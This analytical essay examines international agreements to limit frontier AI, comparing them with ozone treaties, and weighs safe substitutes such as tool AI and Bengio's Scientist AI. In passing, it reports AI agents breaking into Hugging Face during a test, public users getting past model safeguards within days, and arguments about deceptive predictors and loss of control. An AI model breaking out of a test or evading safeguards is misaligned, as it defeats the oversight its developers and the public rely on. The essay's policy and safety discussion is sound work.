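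Gan's largest omission is the risk that inspectors learn military secrets, which Coe and Vaynman described. He counts only the resources that monitoring uses. If exposing its data centres harmed each country as much as paying for the inspections, the total burden of monitoring would double, and in his example there would be no agreement. His dates deserve less trust than the general pattern, which is that the time to respond shrinks as computing power grows. This pattern holds in every variation he tries that begins with some time to respond.

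### Four designs

A workable agreement would need terms that reveal cheating early and make a response believable. Several groups have tried to write them.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The AI Futures Project, which published its proposal, Plan A, in July 2026, thinks people can slow the arrival of superintelligence but cannot prevent it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The group presents the plan through a detailed scenario, *AI 2040*, in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Other researchers want to build verification into chips, and either plan could include this. Finke concentrates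 on how a cap on training should end.

| | What the parties check | Who responds to a violation | What keeps outsiders from racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scher and colleagues' draft** | Size of training runs, location and use of chips, banned research | Member states, first with sanctions and then by disrupting the project | Export controls on chips and chip-making equipment, and benefits for states that join |
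| **Plan A** | Declared computing power, chips, training runs and published research | The rival, by destroying computers built since the deal | Extending the deal to every country with a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain |
| **Verification in chips** | Whether chips are training new models or running old ones | In some versions, any member that holds a key to the others' chips | Nothing, unless export controls keep other chips from them |
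| **Finke's terms** | Computing power used in training, then whether it is safe to raise the limit | Other members, mainly through the cheat's loss of reputation | Pressure to join, with a right for members to leave if an outsider catches up |

The draft treaty measures training in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban is strict enough to rule out training a model like China's DeepSeek-R1, which took about four times the upper limit. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, an advanced Nvidia chip, would have to be kept at a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Intelligence agencies and police would track down existing chips, because even a small share of the world's total would be dangerous if hidden.

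A cap on computing power would not hold back AI for long if researchers kept finding more efficient methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. After five years, a model that once took 10²⁴ operations would take about 4 × 10²¹, too few to be monitored under the treaty. They therefore also want to ban research that makes general AI more capable. Research is harder to monitor than computers, so inspectors would have to rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. They think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. That may be true at first, but a ban lasting decades would also have to cover everyone who acquired those skills later.

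In Plan A, as Gan describes it, the two countries make their agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI has reached the level of the best human experts, and resume in 2040. Each country regulates its own companies while the others verify what they do. According to Rodriguez and Cox, about 99 per cent of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that countries could declare. The first verification equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and it would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. Plan A also argues, they report, that a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with projects run openly.

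That view is less reassuring during the pause, when the open projects stop advancing. In Gan's example, the follower catches up with a paused leader in a year because it learns so much from the leader, even though its own research is worth only 1.7 per cent of the leader's computing power. Publishing research makes cheating easier to see, but it also gives a secret project more to learn from.

Plan A's most unusual feature is how it would respond if the deal broke down. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a rival could trigger kill switches in computers built after the deal. New data centres could also be built in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that the other side could destroy them without bloodshed and with less risk of starting a war. If this worked, it would directly counter the growth in computing power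 that shortens Gan's pause. But each government would have to trust its rival not to use the switches first, whether to win an advantage or in a crisis over something else. That would take much more trust than the channel for reporting incidents that the two countries have agreed on so far.

Plan A also calls for companies in several countries to reach similar levels of ability, so that no single project gains an overwhelming lead. This could work against the plan, because more equal rivals have less time to respond in Gan's model. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement could start at Gan's original monitoring cost. Halving that cost would make an agreement possible again. A more even balance may be safer for other reasons, but it makes good verification more urgent.

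Verification built into chips could cost less and expose fewer secrets if a device could prove what a chip was doing without revealing anything else. The INF Treaty's sensor did something similar for missiles. Scher and colleagues say that such methods are at an early stage, and that owners could defeat them, for example by refusing to update a chip's software, unless inspectors knew where the chip was. Their proposed treaty would therefore begin with inspectors who have continuing physical access. Finke mentions proposals for countries to jointly hold the keys to one another's AI computers, so that any country could halt development by withholding its key, but assumes that no such system will exist when a treaty begins.

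### Ending a limit

Earlier arms treaties have no way for all the parties to decide that the danger has passed. A limit on AI needs one, because the parties give up large benefits for as long as the limit lasts.

Finke recommends an initial five-year cap. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap, which would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. The parties would then have to accept the conditions. If they could not agree, they could extend the cap by two years or end it. The Vienna Convention on ozone also left the hard decisions for later, but Finke wants limits in place from the start because AI develops much faster.

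A condition for raising the cap should show whether AI is safe to develop and leave no room for argument about whether it has been met, but the easier a condition is to check, the less it tends to prove. In one experiment that Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have raised the cap too soon. A condition based on the absence of serious accidents has a different weakness, because anyone who wanted to keep the cap could stage an accident.

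Companies could also prepare for the end of a fixed-term cap. If computing power doubled every six months, as in Gan's example, each country would have about a thousand times as much after five years. Investment would probably slow under a cap, so the real figure should be lower. Even so, raising the cap in small steps, as Finke suggests, seems much safer than letting it expire.

A member could also leave early, with four months' notice, if extraordinary events justified it. Finke chose four months because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about that long to build, and members should have time to stay ahead if an outsider starts building one. If no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, he would leave out the withdrawal clause. An open departure is less dangerous than a secret one because the other members can respond at once, but a country planning to leave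 could prepare long before it gave notice.

### Two countries instead of two hundred

Climate negotiators have to restrain nearly every country, while two countries do most frontier AI training, which should make a limit on it easier to sustain. In the coalition models, a state can gain by leaving a treaty because the remaining members continue without it. If the United States or China left a joint pause, the other would have little reason to continue alone, so neither could expect to free ride on the other's restraint. Two governments can also bargain with and monitor each other more easily than two hundred can.

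The advantage shrinks once other countries are considered. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. A climate treaty that covers nine-tenths of emissions prevents most of the harm, but an AI limit that covers nine-tenths of computing power might only delay it, because a single project outside the limit could build a system that endangers everyone. The United States and China would then need to bring in or restrain other countries, and the chip supply chain gives them better means of doing so than climate negotiators have.

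The reward for cheating also differs. A country that secretly burns more coal saves some money, but one that secretly gets ahead in AI might gain power over its rival. That incentive makes the problem more like nuclear arms control, where having only two main players did not prevent an arms race. With two leading states, an AI agreement is easier to negotiate than a climate treaty but probably harder to keep.

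### An unknown threshold and different beliefs

Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments suggest that an unknown threshold makes cooperation much harder. Scher and colleagues respond to this uncertainty by setting the limit on training low. A low limit gives more protection if they have guessed the threshold wrong, but members also give up more useful AI, so each has more to gain by leaving.

Even an arbitrary written limit, such as 10²⁴ operations, would let both governments know what counts as cheating. This matters because, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm paces itself only while it sees its rival doing the same. If two governments had different ideas of what was safe, one could honestly believe it was holding back while the other saw it racing, and the misunderstanding could start a race. Even with a written limit, a government could still believe that a slightly larger training run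 would do no harm.

Disagreement about the size of the risk is more damaging. Roussel and colleagues assume that both states face the same *C* and leave differing beliefs to later work, but their formulas show what could happen if each state knew what the other believed. If one of the two equally capable states thinks *C* is 4 and the other thinks it is 1, the second will race whatever the first does. The first would have kept a mutual pause but will not pause alone, so it races too. One sceptical government can therefore turn a coordination game back into a race. If the first state thought *C* was 10, it would pause even if the other raced, and the less worried state would probably build superintelligence first.

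Governments may also agree to a limit for different reasons. One may fear losing control of AI, while another mainly fears terrorists, unemployment or a rival's army. They could sign the same cap and then disagree about when to lift it. Finke's cap would lapse after five years unless the parties agreed to extend it, so the least worried party could end it then by refusing. The draft by Scher and colleagues would suit the most worried party because it is meant to last until the dangers have passed, perhaps after researchers have had years of success in making AI safe. A sceptical government would find Finke's terms easier to accept.

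Finke proposes surveying AI experts in the United States and China about which risks they take seriously and what would reduce them. He expects contradictory answers at first, but also some unexpected agreement. Scher and colleagues would reach their full treaty in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. A government that doubts the danger gives up much less by reporting its large training runs than by stopping them, and those reports would give its rival less reason to assume the worst.

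## Frontier AI: a concentrated industry without an agreed safe substitute

States would find it easier to keep a limit on frontier AI if they gave up less by doing so. Governments agreed to phase out CFCs partly because they expected companies to sell substitute chemicals. A substitute for frontier AI would have to supply most of its economic and military value, at a tolerable cost, without the danger. Researchers and companies have proposed several candidates but do not agree that any of them qualifies.

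### What a substitute would have to do

Refrigerators needed a nontoxic fluid that boiled at a suitable temperature. The chlorine in CFCs destroyed ozone, so chemists could look for fluids without chlorine. It is harder to identify what to remove from an AI system, because curing cancer and creating bioweapons draw on much the same understanding of biology. Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop the methods behind current AI, said in Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025) that a cure for cancer would not be worth it if AI also created deadly bioweapons.

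What would count as a safe substitute for frontier AI depends on the danger people fear. If they fear losing control of AI, the harmful part may be the system's pursuit of goals. LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio launched in 2025, holds that an AI can understand the world to any depth without having preferences about how it turns out. But a system with no goals of its own could still be dangerous through misuse, because a terrorist wants the understanding itself. A single substitute may therefore not address both dangers.

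A simple calculation shows how good a substitute would need to be. Suppose frontier AI is worth *V* to a state, and the substitute supplies a share *s* of that value. By refusing the substitute, the state would also gain an advantage over its rival, *A*, but would expose itself to extra expected harm, *D*. It prefers the substitute if

$$D > (1-s)V + A$$

In an example with invented figures, *V* is 100 and *D* is 20. If the substitute supplies 80 per cent of the value and refusing it brings an advantage (*A*) of 30, the state would give up 20 in value and 30 in advantage to avoid a harm of 20, so it refuses. If the substitute supplies 95 per cent and the advantage is only 10, the state would give up 15 to avoid the same harm, so it accepts. For refrigerants, *A* was close to zero because a better refrigerator gave no country power over another.

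Even a small shortfall could be tempting. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), in which Bengio and others proposed one of the candidates, cites an estimate that human-level AI would be worth about 10 quadrillion dollars today. The figure is speculative, but on that scale a substitute that supplied 99 per cent of the value would still leave $100 trillion for whoever refused it. The main candidates compare roughly as follows:

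| | Available now | Main value lost | Main danger left | Rival's gain from refusing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Existing models** | Yes | Later improvements | Misuse, unreliable agents | Large |
| **Tool AI** | Partly | Independent work across many fields | Misuse, conversion into agents | Probably large |
| **Scientist AI** | No | Acting without a check | Misuse, conversion into agents | Probably large |
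| **Restricted frontier models** | Yes | Functions withheld from the public | Loss of control, evaded safeguards | Small |

### Keeping the models that exist

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would stop large new training runs but let people keep using current AI. Current AI is a substitute that already exists, and Aguirre argues in the essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023, last revised 2025) that people have barely begun to exploit what current systems can do.

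The value a freeze would preserve depends on its date. Hindustan Times' *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers* reports that in autumn 2026 OpenAI published solutions to more than 300 open mathematical questions in one day. A freeze in 2024 would have prevented this, while a freeze now would keep models with such abilities in use. But a later freeze also keeps more of the danger. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 would count as existing models, so a freeze now would not remove them. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the risk of disaster continues through a pause until safety catches up.

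Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would mean forgoing useful AI abilities, cost industry and investors money, and give up the American lead. A freeze might also slow safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, set out the argument that researchers need more capable systems to study, because findings about weak systems may not carry over to strong ones. But in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, calls current models an almost endless "gold mine of insight" and says an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He may be right about the next generation of models even if some problems appear only in later ones.

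A country that secretly trained a better model would gain an advantage over a rival that kept using old ones, and that advantage would grow with each generation. A state that already wants to stop training new models can therefore use existing ones as a substitute, but their availability gives a state that wants to lead little reason to stop.

### Tool AI

In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay Keep The Future Human, Aguirre proposes that developers keep building AI but avoid combining autonomy, generality and very high capability. His examples of alternatives include an auction bidding program, which is autonomous but narrow and not very capable; a small language model, which is general but neither autonomous nor especially capable; and the Go-playing program AlphaGo, which is capable but narrow. He would allow systems with two of the three features under careful management.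 Developers could also combine several parts into a larger system whose workings people could follow, provided no single part came close to human-level general intelligence.

Narrow systems have a good record in science. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, earned Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind a share of a Nobel prize. According to Hindustan Times, Isomorphic Labs, a DeepMind spin-off, has 17 candidate drugs in development with related technology. They are not yet medicines, but they show that people can get valuable biology from AI without building a general agent. The same article describes a less narrow system, an "AI scientist" built by the Tokyo company Sakana AI. The company says it can do every task needed to write a scientific paper, and one of its papers passed the first round of review for a leading conference.

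Aguirre wants guarantees for systems that act by themselves, meaning a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe it. Engineers could get these by proving mathematically that a program has a property, such as that a person can always switch it off. They can do this today for short programs and simple properties. Aguirre hopes AI will help them prove much more about much larger systems, though he calls this plan very ambitious. Nobody can yet offer customers a general AI system with such a proof.

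He thinks people might lose "surprisingly little" by using tools. Biologists and chemists would still make discoveries, only more slowly, and humanity could build more powerful AI later if it learned how to do so safely. The delay would still lead to deaths. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later. Aguirre concedes that slower medical progress would do real harm, but replies that cures would be of little use if AI led to a global war or the collapse of society.

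On military value, he argues that superintelligence would take power from whichever country built it, so winning the race would gain that country nothing. He proposes that the United States instead run something like the Apollo programme to develop secure chips, provably secure software and AI for science. This would strengthen its defences, and with fewer flaws in its computers it would have less to fear from a rival's AI. But a government that expected to control its own superintelligence would not accept his premise, and a general system that acts for itself might still outperform tools in a fast-moving battle. His argument is therefore most likely to persuade governments that already fear losing control.

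Tools also leave much of the danger of misuse in place. A powerful tool could help a poisoner as much as a team of hired chemists does now. Aguirre would therefore restrict the public release of powerful models. He thinks tools about as capable as the best current systems are probably manageable, though he answers his own question about this with "a clear...maybe".

### An AI that predicts but does not act

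Scientist AI, Bengio's candidate for a safe substitute, is an attempt to remove an AI's goals while keeping its intelligence. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes three stages.

Software would first rewrite the training material to separate claims from facts. If a website publishes the claim that the Earth is flat, the system learns that the claim appeared there on a certain date. Only things like direct measurements, completed computations and proofs count as known facts. This should let the system learn from what people write without acquiring their goals.

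A predictor then estimates how likely a statement is to be true, given all this evidence. Its training rewards it for explaining the evidence and never for what happens after somebody acts on its answers. This should give it no incentive to flatter users, which a chatbot trained on their approval may learn to do.

Finally, ordinary computer code withholds an answer, or blocks another AI's action, if the predictor estimates that going ahead would raise the odds of harm too much. Suppose the chance of harm is 0.1 per cent if the system withholds an answer and 1 per cent if it gives one. Answering would multiply the odds by about ten, so a system that allows at most a fivefold increase would withhold the answer.

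Bengio and colleagues also prove a limit on how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would too probably cause harm even behind this check:

$$\text{probability of a dangerous predictor} \le C \times R$$

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors among all those with about the same training score, and *C* is the most that training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a million and *C* were 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000. The paper argues that *R* is tiny because serious deception would take many coordinated lies, and that *C* is small because training never rewards those lies. Both claims are plausible, but the proof depends on them. The paper also gives requirements for the software that separates claims from facts, but no finished method for building it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026)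 calls the result a formal case that rests on assumptions, and proposes experiments to test them.

LawZero says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, because the honesty that makes predictions useful also makes deception unlikely. If so, users who want a forecast, a hypothesis or a warning would lose little. But many customers pay for AI that writes software or runs an office, which an AI that only predicts cannot do alone. Somebody has to build an agent around it, and the proof does not cover such agents, or people who misuse honest answers.

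*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* says that someone could turn the predictor into an agent by asking it how to reach a goal, carrying out its advice and continuing to feed it the results. The paper mentions military and economic motives for doing this and concludes that security measures and laws would need to back up technical safeguards. A rival that removed the check would get a less restrained agent. Scientist AI could thus reduce what states give up by joining a treaty, but they would still need to verify how others used it.

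The predictor's most immediate use is as a check on other AI. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes to install a software patch, and the predictor would forecast the likely consequences. *AI Safety* treats the predictor as one part of a wider system that also needs independent verification and operational controls. Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, reports that in July 2026 LawZero had about 40 staff, had not settled on a product, and aimed first to build a safeguard for existing models. If it works, this safeguard would make frontier AI safer but would not be a substitute for it.

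### Frontier models with dangerous functions restricted

Developers can also keep training frontier models but restrict what the public can do with them. They can train a model to refuse certain requests, add software that blocks dangerous answers, or reserve some abilities for approved users. Elon Musk, who leads the AI company xAI, favoured a similar approach. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports him saying that research is unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from public use.

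*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) gives the best general argument for this approach. Amodei accepts that the power of cognition can do great good and great harm, but denies that the risk is fixed. Whether someone can use a model to build a biological weapon depends on which safeguards are added and how well the developer tests them. On this view, the useful and harmful abilities need not be separate inside the model so long as the developer can control who uses them.

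Safeguards on AI models stop casual misuse, but Scher and colleagues cite several studies from 2024 and earlier in which researchers fairly easily found prompts that got past them. In the public challenge that Finke describes, people defeated a model's safeguards within five days. Developers can repair a weakness in a model that runs on their own computers, but not after they publish its weights, because anyone can then strip the safeguards from their own copy.

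Customers would lose less value under these restrictions than under the other candidates, though a hospital's security team might be unable to use a model to look for flaws in the hospital's own network. States would lose almost nothing, because the company and its government could still use the full model. A rival would therefore gain little by rejecting the rules. This makes the restrictions relatively easy to agree on, but it also limits what they can achieve. They do not address the danger that a developer loses control of a model before releasing it. The break-in at Hugging Face, for example, began inside a test.

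### Few suppliers and many copies

Without a substitute, governments could still try to take advantage of how few companies build frontier AI. In an exchange on a web page by Dlal, one commenter calls ozone depletion an exceptionally easy problem because the industry was concentrated and had substitutes. Someone replies that only a handful of companies have frontier models.

Some stages of AI production are more concentrated than the CFC industry was. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of those chips, and Nvidia in the United States designs most of those used for AI. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips in large data centres, which are mostly in the United States or China. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto judged in September 2026 that Anthropic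 and OpenAI dominated the frontier and that other developers would struggle to catch up.

In a concentrated industry, governments have only a few companies to regulate, but those companies do not necessarily want a limit. DuPont expected to profit from a ban because it made both the harmful chemical and its replacement. Chip companies do not make the dangerous models, and they sell more chips when developers race each other. Aguirre says they would still sell huge quantities under a cap, because people would need specialised hardware to train and run smaller models. Chip companies might therefore tolerate a cap, but it would not offer them the gain that DuPont expected.

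A trained model is also easier to spread than a CFC. A refrigerator maker had to keep buying the chemical, whereas anyone can copy an open-weight model. Training one such model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took only about five times as much computing as Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty would allow. A company that keeps its weights secret can still lose part of its lead through distillation, in which competitors train a new model on its model's answers. Amodei wants measures to stop unauthorised distillation and stronger protection against theft.

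Better methods weaken concentration further. If the computing power needed for a given level of capability keeps falling to a third of the previous year's amount, the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power could reach the leader's present level in about two years and one month, and a developer with a hundredth in about four years and two months. The leaders would advance during that time without a cap, but a cap would hold them in place while smaller developers caught up. The number of companies to monitor under the treaty would therefore grow.

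These figures are compatible with Alberto's view of the frontier, because a follower could stay six months behind for years. In commercial competition, the lasting gap matters most, but the risk of catastrophic misuse depends on when the follower reaches the dangerous level, and six months gives governments very little time to prepare. Concentration in chips therefore seems likely to last longer than concentration in dangerous abilities, which is a reason to set a limit early and apply it to hardware.

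### What the companies have asked for

In September 2026 Amodei wrote that the industry "must slow the pace" at which it improves its models, though he did not ask for a halt. He cited the attack on Hugging Face and AI's growing role in building its successors. He proposed outside evaluators with the same access as employees, agreements among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with other governments. Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators without waiting for others to do so. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind voiced support, and OpenAI promised to admit evaluators too.

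In a 2026 open letter, employees also urged the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace frontier AI. Fudenberg and Koh report that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed the letter.

In November Amodei followed his essay with principles for legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists them as risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement, and pacing. Companies may need such laws even to slow down together, because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they produce. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination would need government support for legal reasons.

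The companies have kept raising money to expand. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that xAI raised $20 billion for infrastructure and AI development. By November Anthropic had become the first AI laboratory to sell shares to the public, according to CBS News' *We're racing towards huge dangers*. Such investment gives a company shareholders who expect growth. The companies' warnings could still be sincere, since a company that stopped alone might lose its customers to others.

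The closest parallel is DuPont in 1986, when it supported a cap on CFCs but not a ban, and wanted its foreign competitors to face the same rules. Amodei likewise wants common limits, under which his company could keep selling its product. But CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI depend on their models for most of their revenue and have no other product that could replace it. Both companies could survive the cost of slower progress, so their leaders can support it, but they have much more reason than DuPont had to resist a halt.

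### Protection from competitors

Critics suspect that these companies want rules that protect them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was ahead in the AI race when its head, Amodei, asked for the race to slow down. The company was also preparing to sell shares and telling investors about a market worth $30 trillion. Alberto reports that the Chinese newspaper Global Times accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory monopolies" to hold China back.

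A rule can protect the leading developer or help its rivals catch up, depending on how it works. Suppose every developer had to pay $20 million a year for audits. A company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it, while a new company with $20 million would have nothing left. A limit on how fast the frontier can advance, however, slows the leader and lets others catch up. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the firm that is behind keeps racing while the leader eventually waits for its rival or for safety research. Amodei's principles include both kinds of rule. Lawmakers could reduce the leader's protection by exempting small developers from the costly requirements, as long as their models stayed well below the frontier.

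The charge is harder to answer where China is concerned. Amodei says a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he supports restrictions on selling it chips and chip-making equipment. A Chinese official could believe his fear of AI is sincere and still conclude that his plan would preserve an American lead.

A selfish motive would not make the proposal wrong. DuPont expected to profit from limits on CFCs, and the limits still protected the ozone layer. Karpf agrees that a commercial race makes the risks worse. He objects to letting the industry regulate itself, which is an argument for governments to write and enforce the rules.

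### Could limits produce the substitute?

The best argument against pessimism is that the lack of a substitute today is weak evidence of what companies would invent under a limit. Dugoua's evidence suggests that most of the work to develop substitutes came after governments signed the Montreal Protocol. Until then, customers had little reason to pay more for a replacement. *The success and failure of the Montreal Protocol* repeats a common account that DuPont supported regulation only once it had found substitutes. If that were right, governments would have to wait for a safe AI before they could agree on limits.

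Safer AI could be in a similar position. Developers have little reason to spend heavily on a system that checks itself and sometimes refuses to act if customers can buy one that does neither. Aguirre expects that under a cap, companies would move resources from making models bigger to making smaller ones better and more specialised. Some demand for safety already exists. Patriquin reports that major insurers have balked at covering losses from AI, and cites a forecast that the market for managing AI's risks will reach $21 billion by 2035. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* describes public funding for Scientist AI. That C$300 million is less than a two-thousandth of what four American companies planned to invest in 2026, so the safer design has had nothing like an equal chance.

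The comparison has two weaknesses. First, chemists could measure how much ozone a new compound would destroy before anyone sold it, but nobody has a comparable test for whether an AI system would escape control, so a limit might reward companies for products that only look safe. Second, a cap on computing power gives companies more reason to get the same ability from less computing, and success would make dangerous AI cheaper for everyone, including those outside the treaty. To encourage safety, governments would have to relax the limit for systems that pass demanding tests, or pay directly for safer designs.

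Researchers could look for the effect much as Dugoua did. After a limit took effect, patents and papers on safer designs should grow faster than those in similar fields of AI, especially in countries that enforced the limit and among firms new to the subject. That growth would not be enough evidence, because companies can publish a lot about safety without changing what they sell. Independent testers would also need to find that safer systems were catching up with ordinary ones in performance while withstanding attempts to break them. The companies making the safer systems should then begin to lobby for stricter limits, as DuPont did by 1991.

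The most convincing evidence of a safe substitute would come from buyers who could still choose an unrestricted system. If banks and software companies preferred the safer system at a similar price, it would be a commercial substitute. Armed forces are a harder test because they care about the advantage *A* from refusing the safer system, as well as the value they lose. If an army adopted it while its rival had not, that would show the advantage had become small.
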